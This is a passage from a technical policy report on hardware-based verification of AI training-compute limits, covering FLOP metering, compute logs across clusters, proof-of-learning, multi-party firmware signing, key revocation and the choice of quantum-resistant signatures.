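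Chips also do work that the formula isn't meant to count. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that the operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Engineers call the smaller number model FLOP and the larger one hardware FLOP. At that ratio, an honest developer could declare 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁶, the same figures as in the earlier example of a false statement. Unless an agreement specifies which kind of FLOP it means, a verifier can't tell an honest report from one that hides a third of the run.

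Hardware FLOP is a better choice for a meter than model FLOP, because a chip can count what it executes without any information about the model. Baker and colleagues suggest also capping hardware FLOP per model FLOP, so that an operator can't claim that hidden work is recalculation.

Number formats complicate the count. An A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. Kimpson and colleagues count each operation as one in either format. That seems right for a threshold, since a given model needs about the same number of operations whichever format it uses. If 8-bit operations counted as half, developers could do twice as many under the same cap by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. The rule should also count integer operations, as the revoked American order did, because otherwise developers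 could remove work from the count by converting it to integers.

Many recent models are also sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. The count should include only the operations that the chip executes, because assuming six operations per token for every parameter would greatly overstate a sparse model's training compute.

The compute that a finished model uses to answer users isn't training compute, however long the model reasons. But the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning do shape it, as does any text that another model writes for it to learn from. Petrie and Aarne would count the compute used for both, because they would include every operation that could have influenced the result. Under that rule, a small model trained on text from a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could start with a count of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators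 might want that, because developers can cheaply acquire some of a larger model's abilities by training on its output, but it would put many small developers over the threshold.

### A meter for one chip

Ansari compares three designs for metering a chip.

| Design | How it counts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small blocks | About 10,000 blocks each use up a licensed allowance as the chip works | An attacker has to defeat a great many of them | The blocks are spread across the chip, with no sealed boundary around them |
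| One guarantee processor | An enclosed auxiliary processor monitors the chip's instructions and data | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
| Existing counters | Firmware reads counters that the chip already has | Cheapest | Designed for debugging, and open to firmware |

The small blocks described earlier as an alternative to an enclosure are better at limiting a chip's work than at reporting it. The licence issuer could add up the allowances to get an upper limit on the work done, but would not learn which model it was for. Ansari favours existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and an enclosed guarantee processor where the verifier needs more assurance.

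A guarantee processor still needs data to count training compute. Petrie and Aarne suggest it could read the chip's performance counters, examine the programs the chip runs, or estimate compute from power use. The accuracy of today's counters therefore matters even for a design in which the guarantee processor would replace them as the trusted part.

Nvidia's own engineers have tested how much can be learned from those counters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) combines two readings that can be taken without slowing the chip: its clock speed and the share of clock cycles in which its matrix-multiplication units are busy. An H100 has 132 processing blocks, each able to do 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle. At the units' top speed of 1.83 billion cycles a second, that comes to 989 trillion operations a second. If the units are busy 40%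 of the time, the chip does about 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) operations a second, the rate in the earlier example. The method ignores the chip's other arithmetic units, but matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the FLOP in a typical layer of a language model.

Padding causes a small error. The chip cuts large matrices into tiles of fixed size and fills any gaps with zeros, which it then multiplies like other numbers. For matrices at least 4,096 wide whose dimensions suited the tiles, this added 2–3% on average and 9% at most. For matrices under 512 wide, it could add more than half. After correcting for padding, Pedersen and colleagues estimated the chip's utilisation (its speed as a share of the maximum) to within two percentage points of the true value in at least 95% of their controlled tests.

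They then compared the counters with what the training software had reported for 608 real jobs. Average utilisation was almost identical, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but in individual jobs the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, or about a quarter of the typical value. Some of the largest differences came from errors in the software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation while the counters showed 26%, because it assumed parts of the model were four times their actual width, which tripled the reported FLOP. The developers had nothing to gain from this error, which suggests that regulators who rely on self-reports should expect large errors even from honest companies.

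A verifier can't tell the number format from a busy cycle, however. On an H100, the same cycle yields twice as many 8-bit floating-point operations as 16-bit ones, and four times as many as in TF32, Nvidia's format for AI work. If an operator trained in 8-bit numbers and declared TF32, the verifier would calculate a quarter of the true count. Pedersen and colleagues monitored a run that mixed several formats on 6,144 chips, and to calculate the chips' maximum speed, they needed to know how much of the work used each format. A verifier would have to get that information from the operator or measure it separately.

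More detailed counters can separate the formats, but the usual tool for reading them is slow. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200–5,300% for *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which read 24 counters for each small program that the GPU ran. At that overhead, a 116-day training run would take between four and 17 years. The figure is a poor guide to how much a purpose-built meter would slow training. *Wave* checks whether a model is as large or as small as its operator claims, and the code in sept-usc's *Wave* repository measures the overhead on inference only. *Wave* also relies on Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool that engineers use to debug individual programs.

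A verifier could use the slow counters on one training step in 1,000, which would reduce the overhead to between 1.2% and 5.3%. But the operator would notice the slower steps and could use an honest format only during those. The verifier would also have to check the counters' setup. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) describes how, before a program starts, a closed-source Nvidia library sets which event each counter will record. The verifier would need a signed record of those settings to know what a signed reading had measured.

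Measuring power from outside the chip avoids relying on its counters, but sets only a loose limit on how much computation an operator could hide. For an A100 and a verifier who could also check the declared number format, Kimpson and colleagues found that this limit ranged from 0.41 to 1.16 times what the chip could have done at full speed in that format. The limit can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. Their lowest limit was 0.059, but it required several further restrictions, including a way to observe the chip's clock speed that nobody can yet deploy.

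*FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes a working estimator, tested on two V100s, an older GPU model. The most accurate version had a median error of 10.4% across 88 training configurations. The paper also tests ways to deceive the estimator, and the most successful raised its median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimator reported 41% less than the true amount, enough to make a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP look like 7 × 10²⁵. Six-second pauses also led the monitor to record one training run as four separate jobs. Measuring FLOP more accurately wouldn't fix that mistake, because the monitor failed to recognize that the four pieces belonged to the same run.

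### Adding up across a cluster

To check for a forbidden training run, a verifier can calculate the most computation a cluster's chips could have done, subtract the work the operator has declared and shown to be genuine, and see whether the remainder is large enough for such a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this approach as moderately feasible within a year.

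Chips seldom run near their maximum speed, which makes a declared count hard to check. At full 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100s could do 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds. The run in the earlier example did 1.2 × 10²⁶, or 40% of that, which is within the 35–50% range that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy. Even an operator who declared everything would leave 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained, more than the old American threshold. The chips would have spent much of the run waiting for data or for one another, but a verifier couldn't distinguish this waiting from hidden work without trustworthy meters.

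With trustworthy meters, a verifier could simply add the readings together. That gives a total for the building but not for any one model. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could describe several training runs as unrelated when each had continued from where the last one stopped. Their solution is to follow the data instead of the jobs. It relies on the interlock, the part of a flexHEG design through which all of a chip's traffic passes, and has four steps:

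1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data and how much work each had done.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own log. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the larger count.

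Petrie and Aarne use an example with two chips to explain why separate entries are needed. Chip A does 2,000 FLOP of work and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 FLOP and sends its own result back.

| Event | With one running total | With a log of each source |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | B has 2,000 | B's log: A 2,000 |
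| B does 1,000 FLOP | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, which makes 3,000 |

The running total counts A's first 2,000 FLOP twice. In a real training run, chips exchange results at every step, so the error would soon become enormous. The log avoids this by keeping the larger number, which gives the same result no matter how often or in what order messages arrive. B's entry for A may be out of date, but work that A did after sending its message can't have influenced what B received.

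Data often leaves a chip in a stream, and the chip may keep calculating after the log has gone out. Petrie and Aarne would therefore add a margin to the sender's count and halt the stream if the chip used up that margin. A 20-millisecond transfer would need a margin of about 8 × 10¹² FLOP at the speed in the earlier example. Across 30,000 chips, the margins would add about two billionths to the total. They don't accumulate from message to message, because the receiver keeps the largest count instead of adding the counts.

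The logs are small enough to store. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a million chips would take 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round up to 30. Eight bytes would be too few for the count, because in under 13 hours a chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would exceed the largest number that fits in them.

Sending the logs could be harder than storing them. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant because chips typically exchange gigabytes. But for the log to add no more than 1% to the traffic, messages would have to average at least 2.8 gigabytes for a million chips, or 84 megabytes for 30,000. Developers often split a single layer of a model among several chips, which then exchange much smaller pieces many times per step. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarise the counts of whole groups. This should work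 as long as no chip belongs to two groups, which would bring back the double counting.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log can also miss work that produces no message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. This matters for reinforcement learning, where 100 chips might each try to solve a problem and only the one that succeeds would send its answer on for training. The log would include only that chip's work, although the developer needed all 100 to find the answer. Requiring every chip assigned to a run to report at each update might close this gap, but the rule would rely on the operator to say which chips belong to the run.

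### Recording every operation

A more thorough option is to log the chip's operations. Petrie and Aarne call this log a compute graph, a record of each calculation and transfer that contributed to a piece of data. The developer would declare each step, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the steps to check that the chip had performed them. The same record could help enforce rules on more than the amount of compute, such as rules on the training method.

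By one estimate, a chip runs ten kernels (the small programs that make up a GPU's work) every second, and each takes a kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then produce a gigabyte of logs every second, too much for every chip to keep a full copy.

Ten kernels a second looks low. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, each kernel would have to multiply two square matrices about 27,000 wide. If the matrices were 8,192 wide, which is still large, the chip would run about 360 kernels a second, and the 100,000 chips would produce 36 gigabytes of log. But training repeats nearly the same sequence at every step, so the log should compress well. Sparse models are less regular because the data determines which parameters they use, and a developer can't declare those parameters in advance.

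Such a log might also replace the meter if a verifier could trust it. For one family of Nvidia's kernels, Pedersen and colleagues could calculate the number of operations to within 1,000 FLOP from the kernel's name and the size of the matrices. For other kernels, some of the necessary information is visible only while the program is running.

Parts of the recording system already exist. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that records which kernels a GPU ran, which part of the main program launched each one, and what path each took through its code. They wanted to protect robots from hackers, so they tested it on a small Nvidia board for embedded devices and assumed that the operating system and the GPU's driver were trustworthy. Under a treaty, the operator being checked would control both. The prototype shows that such records can be made without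 changing the chip, but it is unknown whether a large training run could tolerate the slowdown.

### Data from outside the cluster

Petrie and Aarne's log assumes that each chip counts its own work correctly and that nobody mislabels the data coming in from outside. Accurate counting depends on the meters and seals already discussed. The labels are a separate weakness, because an operator could train a model up to the cap, store it elsewhere, clear the cluster's memory, and bring the model back in labelled as ordinary training data. The log would then start again from zero.

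An auditor could guard against this by examining the data first. The auditor would sign hashes of the approved data, which are short codes that change if the data does, and the interlock would compute a hash of everything that entered. The taps proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* could supply separate hashes from the cables leading into the building. But the auditor would have to confirm that people had produced the data, perhaps by tracing a random sample to its sources. That is practical for a library of old books but much harder for text from the internet, some of which AI models wrote.

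The alternative is to delay the use of outside data. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a workload stops at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cluster can use new data only once it is three months old. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten capped runs have only nine waits between them, so the waiting takes 27 months, however many chips are used, and the runs add to that. On the 30,000 chips of the earlier example, each run would take a little over three months and the whole sequence nearly five years. With ten times as many chips, the sequence would take about 30 months.

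A company that answers customers can't hold their questions for three months, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data in immediately and record how much had accumulated. The amount that counts as small depends on the cluster. A service that handled a billion requests a day, each with four kilobytes of text, would take in four terabytes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so an allowance large enough for the service would let in an entire model in half a day. The rule would work better if chips used for training had a much smaller allowance than those serving customers, and if any data passing from one group to the other came with its log.

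### Tying the total to a model

Once the log is reliable, linking it to a model is fairly simple. When the trained model leaves the cluster, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log. If the certificate also includes a hash of the model's parameters, anyone with a copy of the model can check that the certificate belongs to it. A large model leaves in pieces from many chips, but each certificate lists its sources separately, so a verifier can combine the certificates without counting any source twice. Petrie and colleagues would also let these records include hashes of the training data, so a developer could later prove which data it used.

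The certificate covers one exact set of parameters. If a developer adjusts the model afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the model needs a new certificate, which it can get only on chips that keep logs.

Earlier proposals tried to establish the link by repeating part of the training. In the proof-of-learning scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues demonstrated in 2021, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the training that followed, and checks that the result is close to the next snapshot. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal applied a similar record, called a training transcript, to rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally store a hash of the parameters in their memory, and inspectors would collect the hashes from a sample of chips. The developer would then have to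 produce a transcript that accounted for each hash.

Proof of learning lets a developer show that it did the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over who owns it. This establishes a minimum amount of work, but enforcing a cap requires establishing a maximum. A developer trying to appear under the cap would leave work out of the training transcript, perhaps by starting it from parameters that a hidden run had already trained and presenting them as random numbers. Verifiers can prevent that by choosing the starting numbers themselves, but they would still have to examine the training data, which might contain the output of a hidden model.

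Repeating part of a run takes relatively little compute. Suppose a transcript divides the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run into 10,000 stretches, and the developer has falsified 1% of them. Repeating 299 random stretches would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, as with the seals. It would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of the original run, and occupy 1,000 trusted chips for about 104 days. If the developer had falsified only one stretch, for example by jumping to the parameters of a hidden model, a random sample would probably miss it. But the verifier could spot a jump that large by comparing successive snapshots, and Jia and colleagues had the verifier repeat the largest changes first. To hide the jump, the developer would have to spread it over many stretches, and random sampling is good at catching falsification that widespread.

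Repeating a training run exactly is hard because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Nvidia's software selects from several families of kernels according to the chip, the number format and the shape of the matrices, and these may add numbers in different orders. The tiny differences that result can grow over thousands of training steps. If the verifier accepts results that are merely close, a cheater can alter them within the accepted margin.

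*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* deals with inference, where a verifier can repeat sampled work and expect an identical result. In one example, the verifier repeats 3,200 passages of 6,000 tokens each from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which three ordinary server processors could do in about a day. Training adds a backward pass and sums across many chips, so exact inference covers only part of what a verifier would have to repeat.

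Frequent snapshots limit how far the differences can grow, since each repetition starts from the developer's own record. But at two terabytes each, 10,000 snapshots of a trillion-parameter model would fill 20 petabytes, and restarting the training exactly requires further data about the optimiser's state. Neither transcripts nor logs are clearly better. Transcripts need far less special hardware but require a trusted place to repeat the work, where the developer has to reveal its data and methods. Logs keep the data and methods private but depend on every interlock being sound.

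### Training spread over distant sites

A developer can split a training run across several cloud companies. If it divided the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run equally among 13 of them, each would see about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the European threshold. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators could detect such splitting, but the argument depends on each company being able to recognise training on its own chips. The companies would also have to compare records, but Ansari notes that the data they now collect stays with each provider.

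In principle, Petrie and Aarne's scheme works equally well whether two chips are in the same rack or on different continents, because the log travels with the data. Both chips must have interlocks. If one site has none, its results reach the others as unexplained outside data and have to pass an audit or wait.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of seconds might meaningfully slow sites that train in parallel, but this is doubtful for training methods in which groups of chips share only occasional summaries. If the groups exchanged updates every half hour, a ten-second delay would lengthen the run by about 0.6%. Limiting the amount of data sent would work better. An uncompressed update for a trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes, which at one update every half hour is 96 terabytes a day. Even compressed a hundredfold, the updates would come to nearly a terabyte a day, and a limit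 of a few gigabytes on training chips would block them.

A limit that strict would push the developer towards sending something smaller, such as text written by a hidden model, which could pass on some of that model's abilities. If no site had interlocks, verifiers would have no log to examine. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for any count that covers one building at a time, but less so for one that follows the data. Where most chips have no meters, verifiers would again have to look for hidden sites.

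### Algorithms and overheads

Much of the work of adding up training compute is an algorithm problem that researchers could settle with little or no hardware. They could prove that the log never counts work twice, work out when it is safe to summarise groups, and look for a way to include work that produces no message. They could also simulate different allowances for outside data to measure how much a cheater could bring in under each. Negotiators can decide on paper whether to count hardware or model FLOP, how to treat number formats, and whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from.

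The overhead of such a system depends on details of real clusters that are hard to guess. The estimate of ten kernels a second shows how easily a reasonable assumption can distort the result, and the claim that a 30-megabyte log is insignificant depends on message sizes, which developers rarely publish. Researchers could measure both without secure hardware. They could add the log to the software that chips use to communicate, run ordinary training on a few hundred rented GPUs, and record how much it slows down. An operator could easily cheat this version, but that wouldn't affect the measurement. The test would not show how much an interlock slows the traffic, because measuring that requires a physical device in the path.

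The same equipment could measure how far a repeated training run drifts from the original on different chips, and therefore how often developers would have to save snapshots. Counting operations quickly and separately for each number format would probably require Nvidia's help, because the company controls the library that sets up the detailed counters.

In the Nvidia study, Pedersen and colleagues found the threefold error in the training software by comparing the software's counts with counter readings from hundreds of real jobs, which included a kind of model that the software's formula didn't fit. Few outside researchers can observe that many jobs. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes that publicly funded computing centres collect readings from their chips and share them for verification research. Operators could forge these readings, but a public centre that volunteered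 would have little reason to. Its records would let researchers test a counting method on jobs they hadn't designed themselves.

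## Deciding who can update the system and who holds its keys

A chip that reports on or limits AI work will need new firmware after it is installed. Developers will change how they train models, which will make old classifiers less accurate. Negotiators may move a threshold or count operations differently, and someone will eventually find a security flaw. If a design takes three years to reach customers and the chip then lasts another three, any rule fixed in the silicon will be six years old when the chip is retired.

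But anyone who can change a rule can also remove it, which makes the keys that sign firmware the most valuable target in the system. In the earlier example, 100 teams working on the hardware needed 300 days to free 30,000 chips. Someone able to sign firmware could free all of them as fast as the operator could install the new firmware, or send out an update that shut down a rival's data centres.

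### How a chip decides which firmware to run

The manufacturer signs a hash of the new firmware the same way a chip signs its readings, and the chip checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. That key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be impossible to swap for another.

Secure boot applies this check every time the chip starts. The chip first runs a small program in read-only memory, which checks the signature on the next program before starting it. Each program then does the same for the one after it. Every later check therefore depends on the first program and the public key it uses. Petrie and Aarne note that designers often make the chip repeat important steps to guard against the voltage attacks mentioned earlier.

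Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips, shows how a manufacturer can fix the key in place. According to its publisher, the industry group CHIPS Alliance, the chip stores a 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's public keys in fuses, tiny switches that can change only once. The full keys can then arrive with the firmware, because the chip can check them against the hash.

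Signatures alone don't stop an operator from reinstalling old firmware, so Caliptra, like the H100, has rollback protection. It reserves 128 fuse bits for the minimum version number. If each increase uses one bit, the chip can raise its minimum 128 times, enough for 32 years of quarterly increases but only two and a half years of weekly ones. Caliptra also has a single fuse that turns the version check off, so a verifier would want the chip's attestation to include the state of that fuse.

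### Requiring several signatures

On a phone or laptop, one company usually signs the updates. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept that, so Petrie and Aarne propose that an update should need signatures from *k* of *n* named parties. The chip would check an update in four steps:

1. It calculates the hash of the new firmware.
2. It looks up each signer on its list of authorised parties, and skips anyone who is not on the list or whom it has already counted.
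3. It checks the signature with that party's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

The number of signatures could depend on the type of update. In Petrie and Aarne's example, replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might need a smaller one. An update could also change who approves later updates, which is useful when a signatory leaves. But if any three of five parties could approve such a change, they could remove the other two. Changes to the list of approvers should therefore need more signatures than ordinary updates. So should any full firmware update, since it could replace the code that enforces these requirements.

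Suppose there are five signatories, each available 95% of the time, and each key has a 2% chance of being stolen. If these events are independent, the number of signatures required has the following effect.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough signatories are available | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9999% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.997% | 1 in 260 |
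| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 1 in 310 million |

Three-of-five looks like a good compromise. The chance that a thief has at least three keys is about 8 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the chance of having exactly three (10 × 0.02³ × 0.98²). Five-of-five is far safer against theft but would fail almost a quarter of the time because a keyholder was absent. Waiting would help if the absences were short. If availability were independent from day to day, five-of-five would fail three days in a row only 1.2% of the time.

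Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because all five parties might keep their keys in the same model of security module. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance that a flaw in that module exposed every key, that risk alone would be 13 times the three-of-five figure, and requiring all five signatures wouldn't reduce it. Using modules from different makers would help more than adding signatories.

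Refusals wouldn't be independent either, because governments have allies. Two rivals might each insist on a veto, so an update would need signatures from both of them and at least one of the other three. With the same probabilities, enough signatories would be available 90% of the time, and a thief would succeed about 2 times in 100,000. Theft would be less likely than under a plain three-of-five rule, but either rival could block a security fix indefinitely.

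### Making operators install the update

An operator can ignore a signed update. Petrie and Aarne think this is acceptable if the chip only reports, because its attestation would show which version of the rules it was using and the verifier could reject an old one. If the chip is supposed to enforce the rules, voluntary updates aren't enough.

Their solution is to make an expiring licence also name the lowest firmware version allowed. The guarantee processor would then block the AI chip if its firmware was too old or the licence had run out. If the processor measured time by counting cycles instead of using a secure clock, an operator could save up allowance by leaving chips idle. Licences can arrive by any route, so the chips don't need an internet connection. For an isolated cluster, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, so that licences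 could go in without giving data a way out.

Long licences delay when new rules take effect. An operator who renewed a three-month licence just before a rule changed could follow the old rule for more than three quarters of the 116-day training run from the earlier examples, compared with only 6% of the run under a one-week licence.

Short licences make the system fragile. If a dispute stopped all renewals for ten days, every chip on a one-week licence would shut down. With three-month licences whose expiry dates were evenly spread, about 11% would. The guarantee processor's firmware could make the licence length adjustable, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, so that governments could shorten it in a crisis. But the shorter length would only take effect on a chip when its current licence ran out.

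Expiring licences also let a party that refuses to sign stop the chips, when otherwise its refusal would only keep the old rules in place. If licences needed three of five signatures, any three parties could shut down every data centre covered by the agreement by refusing to sign. If they needed all five, any one party could. Licences and rule changes should therefore probably have separate keys and different thresholds. Licence keys would be more exposed to theft because they would be used constantly, but a thief who had only those keys could keep chips running under the old rules and couldn't write new ones.

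Governments that feared a shutdown might want a guaranteed minimum speed. Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback version of the firmware that would run the chip at reduced speed and that nobody could revoke. The right speed is hard to choose. At a tenth of normal speed, 30,000 chips would need over three years for a run that takes them 116 days at full speed, but an operator with 300,000 chips could still finish it in 116 days.

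The fallback also conflicts with rollback protection, which normally prevents a chip from running a flawed version. The chip must always be able to run the fallback. If someone found a way to get full speed out of it, every operator could switch to it, and an update could fix the flaw only if the operators agreed to install it. Keeping the fallback very small would make such a flaw less likely, since there would be less code to check.

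### Who makes the root key

A chip depends on two kinds of root key. One is the public key, or list of public keys, that it uses to check updates, which can be the same in every chip. The other is a secret unique to the chip, from which it derives the keys that sign its reports.

With *k*-of-*n* approval, nobody has to be trusted with a master key for updates. Each party can create its own key pair and share only the public key, and the factory can put a hash of all the public keys into the chip's fuses. Since the hash isn't secret, inspectors can read it from a sample of chips and check it against the agreed list.

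Deciding who should create each chip's unique secrets is harder. If the factory creates them, it can keep copies. If each chip creates its own, the parties have to trust its random number generator, which could be subtly weakened so that its designer can guess the secrets. No published proposal settles this question for chips that rival governments both have to trust. Taking sample chips apart can reveal a changed circuit but can't show that a factory kept no copies.

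### When a signing key leaks

In 2023, a ransomware gang published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. The security company Binarly found that the files included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products, as well as keys used by Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, on 116 products. The leak of the Boot Guard keys was especially serious because the factory had fixed the hash of the matching public key in each machine's fuses, where no update could change it. MSI had told customers to get firmware only from its official website. That advice helps owners avoid malicious firmware, but it can't stop an owner who wants to install it.

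In another case, Binarly reported in 2024 that more than 200 computer models used a test key whose private half had been posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The key was labeled as not to be trusted. This key was in rewritable memory, so manufacturers could replace it, but each had to issue new firmware for its own models, and owners had to install it.

A chip can carry spare keys in case one leaks. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes a table in which the boot code marks a leaked key as revoked and then uses the others. The number of spares installed at the factory limits how many times a key can be replaced. Caliptra's fuses have four revocation bits for one type of key, four for another and 32 for a third. If each bit stands for one key, a manufacturer with four keys could replace a leaked one three times. In a five-party system, each party might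 want its own set of spares, stored separately so that one theft doesn't take them all.

Revocation has to reach the chip before malicious firmware does, because an operator with enough stolen keys could install firmware that ignores both revocations and licences. The verifier could still detect this firmware if the chip's unchangeable boot program recorded a hash of whatever firmware it started, and the attestation included that hash. Caliptra's boot program uses a method of this kind, in which the keys that sign a chip's reports depend on the code it has loaded. The verifier would accept reports only from firmware on a published list, so it would reject those from the operator's firmware.

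A leaked update key is therefore less damaging to a system that only reports than to one that enforces rules. The operator could use it to free its chips, but they could no longer produce acceptable reports. How to regain control of them is an open question. Somebody would probably have to visit each machine and, if the fuses had no unused keys left, replace the chip.

### Choosing a signature scheme that may have to last

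Even if nobody leaks a key, an attacker could forge signatures by breaking the mathematics behind them. Most current devices use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA, which a large enough quantum computer could forge, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer quantum-resistant signatures. But Ansari notes that in the design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each block would have its own ECDSA circuits, and public keys in memory that the factory writes permanently. If ECDSA were broken, all the blocks would fail.

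Quantum-resistant signatures would be difficult to fit into those blocks. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* gives 96 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature and 4,627 for one made with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of a newer US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. Storing 4,627 bytes in ordinary on-chip memory takes about 220,000 transistors, while each block has a budget of 40,000. A block might be able to process the signature in pieces, but a guarantee processor could handle it much more easily.

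Newer schemes have also been tested for less time. HAWK, a candidate in a competition for quantum-resistant signatures run by NIST, the American standards agency, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to recover the private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

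No product used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it from the competition. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, takes the episode as evidence that the evaluation process worked. That is fair for a candidate, because its designers can withdraw it, but a chipmaker that had already built HAWK into its chips would have had to replace them.

ML-DSA has so far held up better. In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for attacking module lattices, the mathematical structures on which ML-DSA depends. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that the algorithm would need vastly more computation to attack the current standards than the best known attacks do. It has an advantage only for much larger lattices than the standards use. However, CIRG expects improvements in the near future, and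 nobody knows whether they will make the standards easier to break.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends that current users of ML-DSA, which some systems already use to sign software, do nothing for now except prepare to change keys or algorithms later. This advice is sensible for anyone who can make that change, but a chip with a fixed signature scheme can't.

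In the same week, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and reported that NIST's quantum-resistant standards are unaffected. Because they didn't name the affected schemes, a chip designer can't tell whether ECDSA is among them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

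Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had published advice stressing that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength, and telling organisations to identify equipment they can't patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A governance chip with a fixed signature scheme could easily have the same problem.

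Some part of the chip has to be unchangeable, because secure boot needs a first check that nobody can alter. A designer can keep that part small and use the most conservative scheme available. Hash-based signatures are a good candidate, since they rely only on a secure hash function, which other signature schemes need as well. One family, which includes a scheme called LMS, allows only a limited number of signatures per key, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice. These restrictions are manageable for firmware, which needs few signatures, but the ban on reuse makes backup copies of the key risky. SLH-DSA doesn't require the signer to track which parts have been used, but its signatures are larger. Later checks, including those on licences, could use schemes that an update can replace.

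CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. If a chip requires both an elliptic-curve signature and a hash-based one, a forger has to break both schemes. Where several parties sign updates, they could also spread the risk by using different schemes. Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five parties, and two use one scheme, two use another and the fifth uses a third. Someone who breaks any one scheme can forge at most two signatures, which isn't enough. The other parties, at least three of them, could sign an update to replace the broken scheme. They would have to act quickly, because a forger with two signatures would need only one more. If each of the three remaining keys had a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 5.9%.

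### How much OpenTitan and Caliptra already do

Several of these functions exist in products. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip that a coalition including Google began designing in 2018. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* that the chip was in commercial use. lowRISC, the non-profit that hosts the project, adds in *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* that Google expected to install the chip in its data centres later that year.

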